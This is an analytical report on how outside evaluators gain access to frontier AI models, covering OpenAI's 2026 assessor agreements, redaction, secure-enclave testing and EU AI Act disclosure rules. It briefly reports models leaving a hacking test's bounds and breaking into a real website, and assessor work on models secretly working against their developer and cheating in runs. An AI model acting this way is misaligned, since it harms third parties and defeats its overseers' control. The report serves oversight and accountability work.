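#### The October negotiations

In October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One of them said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

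The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the embedded teams at work. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the second applied to whole organisations, it could make evaluators hard to find, since few organisations do this work and METR was dealing with both companies.

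Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. This right is an exception to the promise of publication "without editorial control", and it applies to the evaluators who have the least bargaining power. If Anthropic's concern is that new evaluators don't yet know which details are sensitive, a right to redact those details would be enough.

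OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. If that was already the standard, the July pilot was an exception. The 2025 contract excerpts were stricter, requiring OpenAI's written approval of the whole publication. Reuters saw a contract between an AI company and an evaluator that still barred publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

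### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They would receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These could include model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems.

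The table compares these agreements with Faculty's at Anthropic. The terms come from Anthropic's post and from the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, which thezvi quotes at length. Some details on staff contact and publication come from the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio) and from Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

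| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Systems | Staff contact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (at Anthropic) | Testing models and safeguards, assessing alignment | Not announced | Access "comparable to an employee's", details undecided | Directly with employees | Undecided in September |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, six people | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems | Approved staff, others on request | Two reports, OpenAI may redact confidential information |
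| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of monitoring to follow if the two sides agree its scope | Not announced | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records, all from that run | Not announced | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Approved researchers | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
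| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying models' internals | Not announced | "Deep access", not specified | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Will publish findings as work proceeds |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR chooses its own priorities within the selected run. It can read the model's records and also test saved copies of it, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do with the main model in that attack. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour and had also asked to examine internal incidents.

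The most serious restriction on publication applies to Transluce, which can test unreleased models but can't tell the public what it finds about those that OpenAI keeps for internal use, such as the one that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Customers and journalists can test released models, but nobody else outside OpenAI can test the internal ones, so the public depends entirely on the assessor.

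As thezvi observes, Goodfire's arrangement looks more like ordinary contract work, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Its help could well make the models safer, but the other three can more plausibly claim to be checking OpenAI on the public's behalf.

OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the September White House accord. That accord is voluntary and includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work, so almost any outside assessment would satisfy it. The four agreements can comply with the accord and still fall short of Altman's promise. According to thezvi, the announcement did not mention that promise.

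### What redaction notes and attestations tell readers

Like the report on the Hugging Face attack, the *Frontier Risk Report* opens with a redaction statement, this one covering all four companies. Readers can infer that the evaluators, who saw the redacted material, did not think it would change their conclusions.

A reassuring statement is informative only if the evaluator was free to write a worrying one. Suppose developers remove something important from 20 of every 100 reports. If evaluators always disclose this, readers can trust the 80 reports without a warning. If their contracts forbid them to mention redactions, no report carries a warning, and readers have to assume a one-in-five chance that something important is missing. If evaluators disclose only half of the important removals to stay on good terms with developers, 90 reports carry no warning, and 10 of those, or one in nine,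 are missing something important.

For example, the contract for the July pilot ruled out such a warning, so readers of the public summary could not assume it was complete just because it had no redaction note.

Apollo has better terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and can list the questions it could not examine. If OpenAI removed the evidence for a damaging conclusion, readers would still learn the conclusion and why they couldn't check it. But they would have to trust Apollo's judgment, and OpenAI could publicly dispute the conclusion after withholding the evidence for it.

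Apollo's agreement has a second mechanism for information from conversations with OpenAI's staff. Apollo can't publish this information unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, which is a formal confirmation. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a training run continued for two days after a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour. Apollo can look for the alert and the dates in the monitoring records. If it finds them, it doesn't need OpenAI to attest to the account, though OpenAI might still redact the details. If the records are incomplete or Apollo can't access them, it has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI confirms the account, it accepts responsibility for the claim, which is useful to readers when the claim is damaging. An attestation that reflects well on OpenAI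 is worth less, because readers have only the company's word for it.

If OpenAI declines, readers learn that Apollo heard something it considered relevant and that OpenAI wouldn't confirm it. They can't tell whether the claim was false, confidential or embarrassing. This is still much better than a rule that lets a company block a claim without readers knowing.

When no other proof is available, an attestation requirement lets OpenAI decide whether a claim appears at all. There are reasons for some rule of this kind, since employees get things wrong, repeat gossip and sometimes have grudges, and a company should have a chance to correct a mistaken account. But Apollo could reduce these risks by seeking a second source or printing OpenAI's denial next to the claim, as a newspaper would.

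The limits on access also make the requirement harder to meet. Assessors at OpenAI can't read staff Slack messages, which might have independently confirmed what an employee told them. And asking OpenAI to attest to a claim might reveal who made it, especially if only a few approved employees knew about the subject. An employee who understands this will probably be more careful about what they say.

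### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Critics of the November agreements mostly compared them with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could use Slack. The assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on Apollo's approved list. Von Arx argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots, which a list drawn up by the company may prevent. Mother Jones added that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams as well.

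"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, because many employees can't see everything, and few outsiders would expect to read the legal department's messages. In October, METR wrote more precisely that independent experimenters should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure typical of "an employee studying similar questions". By that standard, OpenAI needn't open every internal channel, but an assessor of training runs should be able to read the messages between the people running them. A developer worried about unrelated secrets could open only those channels.

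#### Former safety staff

The criticism from OpenAI's former staff is harder to weigh. In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to embedding assessors.

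Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's tweet "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access, although Altman had already made his public promise.

Both men were unusually well placed to observe these dealings, and both have a reason to be angry with OpenAI. Their account of the terms largely matches what OpenAI and the assessors have published, so readers needn't rely on their word for that. Only OpenAI's own records could show whether it planned to back away from its promise or found it harder to keep than Altman had expected.

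Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could also affect the assessments. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Staff who have seen two colleagues link their firing to contact with evaluators will probably be cautious even with approved assessors. OpenAI could counter this by stating publicly that employees may speak freely to embedded assessors and won't be punished for it, which would also meet the open letter's demand for protection from retaliation.

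#### "No standards" and "first phase"

OpenAI told NPR that there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The point about standards is fair, and Anthropic had made it in September. There is no accepted rule on whether an assessor should read internal messages or how long a company may take to review a report.

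Related standards do exist, however. AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, requires sufficient access and resources for assessments. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped to write it and has adopted it. SecureBio has also published reports on its pre-release tests independently of the developers, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Evaluators had therefore written down at least part of what they needed, and the open letter and METR's October proposal added more.

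The lack of a standard also doesn't explain why the terms fell short of OpenAI's promise, which it made without waiting for a standard. Standards usually set a minimum, and nothing prevented OpenAI from giving more. The argument is stronger for details that Altman's promise left open, such as how to handle statements by employees. On those, Apollo's terms may turn out to be a useful first attempt.

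The argument that this is only a first phase is stronger. A company that has never had outsiders reading its training records for months has good reason to start with a few of them and learn from the problems. Apollo's four months are much longer than the six days of the Hugging Face inquiry, and its right to explain redactions improves on the July pilot. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow but considered the agreements reasonable collaborations and a good thing if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

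But Amodei's proposal, which Altman had endorsed, called for "ongoing" access, and in November OpenAI had firm plans only for limited projects. None of the four assessors has the task that Amodei listed first, checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 comes closest, as it would include information about how test results influence model release decisions.

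OpenAI could make the "first phase" argument much more convincing by publishing a date for employee-like access and a list of what that access will include. METR's second assessment may give an earlier sign of whether access will expand. OpenAI said in November that it intended a broader study than the July pilot, but that it and METR had not yet agreed on the scope.

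## Good reasons to withhold, and ways to give access safely

Developers have good reasons for some of the restrictions that outsiders complain about. Publishing a test can ruin it, and a few transcripts would help someone build a weapon. But a reason to keep a file off the public internet may not justify withholding it from an auditor, and the reason may stop applying after a year.

### Test questions that leak into training

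A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well by recalling them, and nobody can withdraw a question once it has spread. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such contamination inflates scores and that the effect grows with model size.

Running a test can leak its questions, because an evaluator who uses the developer's programming interface sends them to the developer in readable form. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) reports that the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore let OpenAI's o3 model attempt only their "semi-private" questions and held back the fully private ones. The scoring method may need protecting too. The paper gives the example of Volkswagen, whose software detected when a car was undergoing the official emissions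 test and let it pollute more the rest of the time.

Testers can therefore justify hiding the questions, the answers and some scoring details from the public and from every company that trains models while the test is in use. After that they can publish them. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, keeps unused prompts in reserve so that it can rotate them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

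Contamination doesn't justify hiding a test from an independent reviewer who trains no models. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they were public, and a secret test with as many faults would look fine until somebody independent read it. Contamination is also a weak excuse for a developer to hide a test it wrote itself, since its own staff can already train on the questions.

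### Results that would help an attacker

A record of how an AI agent broke into a program can help others do the same, but secrecy can end once the owner has fixed the flaw and users have had time to install the fix, which may take months. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a nerve agent is worse because no comparable fix exists, so there is no clear point at which secrecy can end. While secrecy is needed, both kinds of material should be kept from the public and most researchers, but government specialists already handle such information and can check the records on the public's behalf.

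Scores are much safer to publish than the test data behind them. In October 2026 Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, developed with CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI). Scale withheld the data so that models could not learn it, but reported that the roughly 30 models it tested were right about half the time and the best about 67% of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. An attacker could use these figures to choose a model, but could learn much the same by trying a few.

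Testers can sometimes withhold only the answers. *Hashmarks* describes a protocol for testing models in sensitive fields without revealing unnecessary details of the correct answers. A tester could, for example, publish a cryptographic hash of each answer, which is a code calculated from the text that doesn't reveal it, so that anyone could check a guess. The method is weak for short answers, because an attacker can try every possibility until one matches.

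### Personal data in logs

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Removing their names doesn't always hide who they are, because a town, a job and a rare disease may together identify one person. A developer can justify never publishing users' raw conversations. It can also justify giving auditors or court experts only versions with identifying details removed, and limiting how they copy them.

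Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding test records, because most tests use tasks that someone wrote or collected for the purpose. For example, the transcripts of a model fixing 500 open-source bugs contain little personal data beyond the names of programmers who had already put their names online.

Researchers are also working on ways to check private records without reading them. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes SealCall, a system that scores the risk of an agent's next action while the data stays encrypted. The researchers trained and tested it on 1,252 records of past actions, so it is unclear how well it would work on a live agent or against an attacker trying to fool it.

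### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned two years of improvements at once could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. But the estimate also suggests that these secrets soon become outdated, since a developer will probably have replaced much of a two-year-old method.

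A developer can justify hiding the details of a model's design and training from competitors and the public for perhaps a year or two. It has less reason to hide them from an evaluator who doesn't work for a rival and has signed a confidentiality agreement, and almost no reason to hide which version of the model the evaluator is testing. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing else about it. They also mention that a developer may keep its training data secret to protect itself from copyright claims, which is not a good reason to withhold it.

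Model weights need stronger protection, because whoever copies them has nearly the whole product. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals, and the developer can't switch off the stolen copy. That justifies keeping the weights on the developer's own machines, at least until people can freely download equally capable models, but not refusing to let evaluators run experiments on them there. Token probabilities carry a smaller risk. An attacker who collects enough of them can work out parts of the model's design, but Bucknall and colleagues think legal agreements could plausibly deal with this.

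### Outsiders' own security

Every outside organisation with deep access is another target for thieves. Tlaie and Farrell list model theft, manipulation and the removal of data among the dangers of remote evaluations. Evaluators had several security failures in 2026.

METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave it access to public models in March and used about $600,000 in credits. In May, while attackers were probing its systems, METR discovered that a fault had exposed some sensitive model data, though it believes nobody took any.

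In late July, models from OpenAI and another company went outside the bounds of a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute and used real outside services, according to OpenAI (2026). In tests by Irregular, a security company, a configuration mistake let OpenAI's models reach the internet, and one of them broke into a real website that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise.

A developer can reasonably ask an evaluator to prove that its security is adequate, and suspend sensitive access while the evaluator repairs a breach. METR's data categories show how to limit such a suspension. There are four: published material; unpublished data and keys for public models; data and keys for private models or hidden reasoning; and company secrets such as training methods and internal incidents. METR keeps the last two behind internal barriers. The stolen key was for public models, so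 the theft was a poor reason to cut off anyone else's access to those models. Developers also can't reasonably demand a perfect security record, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from OpenAI's own test environment that July.

### Mutual privacy

Taken separately, most of these problems have a simple solution. If only the weights are secret, the evaluator can send its test to the developer. If only the test is secret, the developer can send the model to the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues describe what happens when both are secret. They call the model's owner M and the evaluator E. P_M is what the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the equivalents for the other side. A mutual privacy problem exists when

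P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

which means that each side needs at least one thing the other wants to hide.

The evaluator may need the model's internals, which the developer guards. The developer rarely needs the test questions, but it wants to check that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits, and monitoring the evaluator's work reveals the questions. Many evaluators rely on developers' promises to store nothing. These promises are hard to verify, and even an honest company can leak questions into its training data by accident.

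Bucknall and colleagues argue that most earlier proposals protected only the developer. Evaluators had little power to ask for more, because a developer that disliked their terms could walk away from a voluntary test. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly written law could reverse the imbalance and put model security at risk.

After an audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach in detail. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can instead give evaluators more information about the model. The evaluators will waste some time rediscovering what the developer knows, but that may be acceptable in exchange for independence.

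The second objection is that outsiders can't judge the quality of a secret test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a body that accredits evaluators, and more openness in fields where the questions aren't dangerous. Accreditation seems the weaker idea, since a competent organisation can still write a bad test.

They saw three possible solutions. A trusted intermediary could oversee the whole evaluation, or cryptography or special hardware could protect each side's secrets. In 2025 the hardware approach had got only as far as a demonstration that used five test questions on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

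### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026 Google and several partners announced that outsiders had tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side seeing the other's secrets. The main evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

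The test ran in a secure enclave, a computing environment that keeps data encrypted in the machine's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives the fullest account. Half of its 30 authors work for Google, but it openly describes the setup's weaknesses.

1. One side starts an enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
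2. Each side asks the enclave for a fingerprint of the software it is running. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key based on secrets built into it at the factory, and each side compares the result with the fingerprint it expects. This is hardware attestation.
3. Each side uploads its code. It may black out parts of the code, provided that those parts use only functions from an agreed list that can't send data out.
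4. Both sides approve the code, and nothing runs until they do.
5. The model's weights and the test prompts enter the enclave through encrypted connections, and the model answers the prompts.
6. The enclave releases the results to whichever side the two have chosen, and then shuts down.

AVERI used prompts from AILuminate's reserve that no model had ever processed to try to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, among other things. AVERI encrypted the prompts, and its staff decrypted and graded the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, the non-profit that made the PySyft software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see either evaluator's prompts or the model's responses.

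| In AVERI's test | Google could see | AVERI could see | The public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Code for running the model | Yes | Part of it | No |
| Test prompts | No | Yes | No |
| The model's answers | No | Yes | No |
| AVERI's findings | In a confidential report | Yes | No |

#### Where AVERI had to trust Google

The pilot fell short of its design in three ways. Gemini relies on proprietary code that Google couldn't easily replace with open-source equivalents, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or confirm that all of it used only approved functions. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

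An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer conspire against them. Here the cloud provider was also the company whose model AVERI was testing. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup, which was reasonable for a trial. A government with secret questions about cyberattacks would probably want another company to run or at least verify the enclave.

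Attestation also doesn't by itself prove that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes running audits in enclaves so that users can verify they are dealing with a compliant model, and presents a prototype.

In the pilot, AVERI had black-box access, which protects a test's questions but doesn't help anyone search for hidden objectives. Enclaves could allow more access. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells them, describes work with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on grey-box tests in which the auditor receives only the results of an agreed computation.

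Trask and colleagues put the extra computing needed for safe access at under 5%, and say that the legal agreements and code review are the main burden. But Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics chip, and the largest models will need clusters of them.

#### Why there was no public score

AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some qualitative findings and a small set of figures, according to MINT Research, but nobody published a safety score. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), refers readers to the technical report for the "methodology and findings". That report has a section on the setup but no results, and neither document explains the omission.

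The most likely explanation for the partners not publishing the result is that they wanted to show that the method worked, and because AVERI's sample was too small to reveal much about Gemini. If a model gives two harmful answers to 50 prompts, for example, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Google may also have preferred to keep the result private. The enclave didn't require secrecy, since a percentage reveals neither the weights nor the questions, and the partners could have published it with its margin of error.

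Google hadn't promised a public score, so withholding one was not obstruction. AVERI's access let it judge how the model responded to its prompts, but the public learned only that such a test is possible. A developer that owed the public a checked safety claim could follow the same procedure correctly and still leave the claim unchecked, because the enclave protects the questions and the weights, but the two sides decide by contract who sees the result.

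### Measures short of an enclave

Most disputes over access can be settled without special chips. A developer that can't yet release its transcripts can publish a list of every run and a digital fingerprint of each transcript on the day it announces a score. Changing a single character in a transcript changes its fingerprint, so when the developer releases the transcripts once it is safe to do so, anyone can check that they haven't changed. The developer could also leave an encrypted copy with a government institute, which would open it if somebody disputed the score in the meantime. The developer could still forge records before fingerprinting them, but it couldn't alter them later in response to criticism without being detected. The delay also has to be short enough for the transcripts to be useful, since transcripts released two years late would describe a model that few people still used.

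If the whole set is too sensitive to share, the outsider can choose a sample. Suppose a model cheated in 25 of 500 runs. An outsider who draws 60 transcripts at random has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the 25, while a developer that picks the 60 can easily leave them all out. Random choice also reveals unintended gaps, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation.

An independent checker can review redactions in the same way, by comparing a random sample with the original text. If the checker finds no unjustified redactions among 300, the true share of unjustified redactions is very probably below 1%. Nobody could have read all the redactions in the *New York Times* case, but a checker with a sample of 300 would probably have noticed within a day if the tool was routinely masking the names of newspapers. Evaluators who certify the redactions in their own reports do part of this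 job, but they are not fully independent because they hope the developer will invite them back.

On-site reading suits material that the developer can't let leave its premises, such as training records. MINT Research reports that in July 2026 Apollo Research proposed letting outsiders examine models saved partway through training, including large amounts of their raw reasoning. The outsiders would use machines that the developer controls and that limit how much data can leave. Apollo also suggested a simpler trial in which the evaluator sends its grading instructions and the developer runs them. That keeps the reasoning in-house, but it shows the developer how the evaluator grades and requires the evaluator to trust the developer's figures.

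Reading on site works only if evaluators can stay long enough and use proper tools, conditions the company in *Pickett* did not offer. Letting evaluators install their own search software on the developer's machines reveals no more secrets than making them scroll through the files, because the files stay in the same room either way.

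## What AI laws require developers to disclose

AI laws mainly require developers to publish or file documents that describe their models. They seldom require developers to set up an enclave or a supervised reading room, so outsiders usually depend on the developer agreeing to provide one. The EU's AI Act also lets a regulator demand the model itself, but it gives researchers and journalists no such right.

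### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The most capable ones count as models with "systemic risk", and their developers have extra duties. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

| Source of the duty | Who gets access | To what |
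|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Everyone | A summary of the training data, on an official template |
| Article 91 | The Commission | Documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | The model, possibly including its weights and source code |
| Code of practice (voluntary) | Evaluators the developer chooses | "Appropriate" access to models with systemic risk |

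Under *Article 101*, as published online by the European Commission, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million. The grounds for a fine are breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, answering it incompletely or misleadingly, or failing to open a model for evaluation. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and negligence is much easier to prove than a plan to obstruct.

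### The training-data summary

Article 53 requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, following a template from the Commission's AI Office. The Act's preamble says the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. A newspaper publisher, for example, should be able to get some idea of whether a developer trained on its articles. This stated purpose makes the summary easier to judge than most disclosures.

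Even a fully completed training-data template may not tell a publisher whether a developer used its work. Developers have to list only some of the websites they collected data from. Small companies can list just the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Developers also have to list certain private third-party datasets only if those datasets are publicly known, and can describe the others "in a general manner". A developer that bought a collection of articles from an obscure broker might therefore mention it only briefly. The Commission accepted these gaps to protect trade secrets, so a developer that uses them is not obstructing anyone.

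Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they may leave out information that they can't recover, or that would be disproportionately burdensome to recover, as long as they state and justify the gap. This is a sensible way to treat old records because readers learn what is missing and why.

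#### The 2026 study

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the summaries. It breaks the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gave its name and, separately, its contact details. Each check scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and more important checks carry more weight. The checks add up to a transparency score, which measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, which measures whether people can find the document and understand it.

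A January 2026 search for published summaries, done with search engines and by hand, started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. It found none from these six companies, but it found four elsewhere and a similar document from Microsoft.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
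| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's document left out whole sections. Where the template asks about collected data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't describe the data. But Microsoft never called the document its official summary, and because it released Phi-4 before August 2025, it had until 2027 to publish one. The document deserved its low score, but the score doesn't show a breach.

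The other four are more informative about what developers can do. SpeakLeash is an open collaboration, and the Swiss initiative makes its models openly available. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) concludes that if small teams can manage a good summary, rich companies can too. This is a strong reply to any claim that the template is too burdensome, but not to every objection. A company that competes on its data gives up more by describing it than an open project that has already decided to reveal its data. Bria AI says it trained only on licensed material, so it had little to describe.

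The scores also don't measure whether a summary is true, because the evaluators had the documents but not the training data. A developer that reports using no synthetic data (text or images that another model generated) may skip the follow-up questions without losing marks, and would score just as well if the report were false. One person scored the summaries and another checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements, so it is hard to know how closely other evaluators' grades would match.

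#### After enforcement began

In December 2025 the campaign group Open Future complained, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), that OpenAI and Google had included only very brief descriptions of their training data in the documents that accompany their models. Both companies told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements.

Developers published summaries as the enforcement date approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that Pandit's team at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 by 7 August. By early December, the team had graded 64 of the 80 summaries listed in its online tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. By then, all six developers that had published nothing in January had summaries.

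| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models listed as lacking a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | 2 | C+ and C | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, one C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |

The threat of fines seems to have led developers to publish summaries, but not very detailed ones. Nine of the 64 summaries earned an A or A+ on at least one measure, and all nine came from five smaller organisations: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria AI and Aleph Alpha. Twenty-seven summaries scored D+ or lower for usefulness.

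A C grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law. The grading method counts the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward developers that disclose more than the law requires, so a company can lose marks for a legal omission. The specific faults that the AI Accountability Lab described in August are better evidence of a breach than the grades.

Developers must list in the template the websites they collected data from, yet the lab found no developer that had named them. Some had also left out the names of their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Publishers need those names to block the crawlers. Leaving a required field empty is not formal compliance, and the Commission can order the developer to fill it in.

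The treatment of Common Crawl comes closer to obstruction. Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages, published in a series of dated releases. Most developers said they had used it but not which releases. A publisher that knew the releases could search them for its own pages, but as it is, the publisher learns only that the developer used some part of an enormous, widely used archive. Naming the releases would take one line, even if a developer could argue that the Act's preamble asks for summaries that are broad "instead of technically detailed". A developer would also struggle to explain why the releases must be secret when the archive is public.

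The wording of some summaries has a similar effect. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The lab also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, although developers are supposed to publish the summary alongside the model.

Some missing summaries may have a legal explanation. In August the lab noticed that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that outsiders used to read the Hugging Face transcripts. If OpenAI built Sol by modifying Luna, it might not owe a separate summary, unless the changes were large enough to make Sol a new model. OpenAI hasn't said whether this exemption applies, so outsiders can't tell. The lab calls its list of 46 models without summaries preliminary.

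According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not check the content of each summary against the training data, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel of independent experts. A publisher with good grounds for a complaint will often have found them outside the summary, for example in records the developer had to hand over in a lawsuit.

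### Questions from the Commission

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask developers for the documentation the Act requires them to keep, and for any other information needed to assess their compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information requested and the deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of the whole system, because the AI Office can't tell whether developers are following the rules without reliable information.

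The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the EU authorities, found the AI Office very cooperative until then. The European Commission still calls informal talks with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when those talks fall short.

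Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. The first covered safety and security, including whether independent outsiders had evaluated the models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined the informal talks. It asked for the summaries and an account of how the companies respect copyright. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) pointed out that a request is not a finding that a company did anything wrong.

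*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Hugging Face investigators had no mandate to answer these questions.

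A developer would find it fairly hard to satisfy Article 91 while telling the Commission nothing. The fine for incomplete answers removes the usual advantage of a narrowly literal reply, and the Commission can ask again. But the answers go to the Commission, which hasn't named the companies it questioned. A developer could reply fully and honestly without customers, researchers or journalists learning anything.

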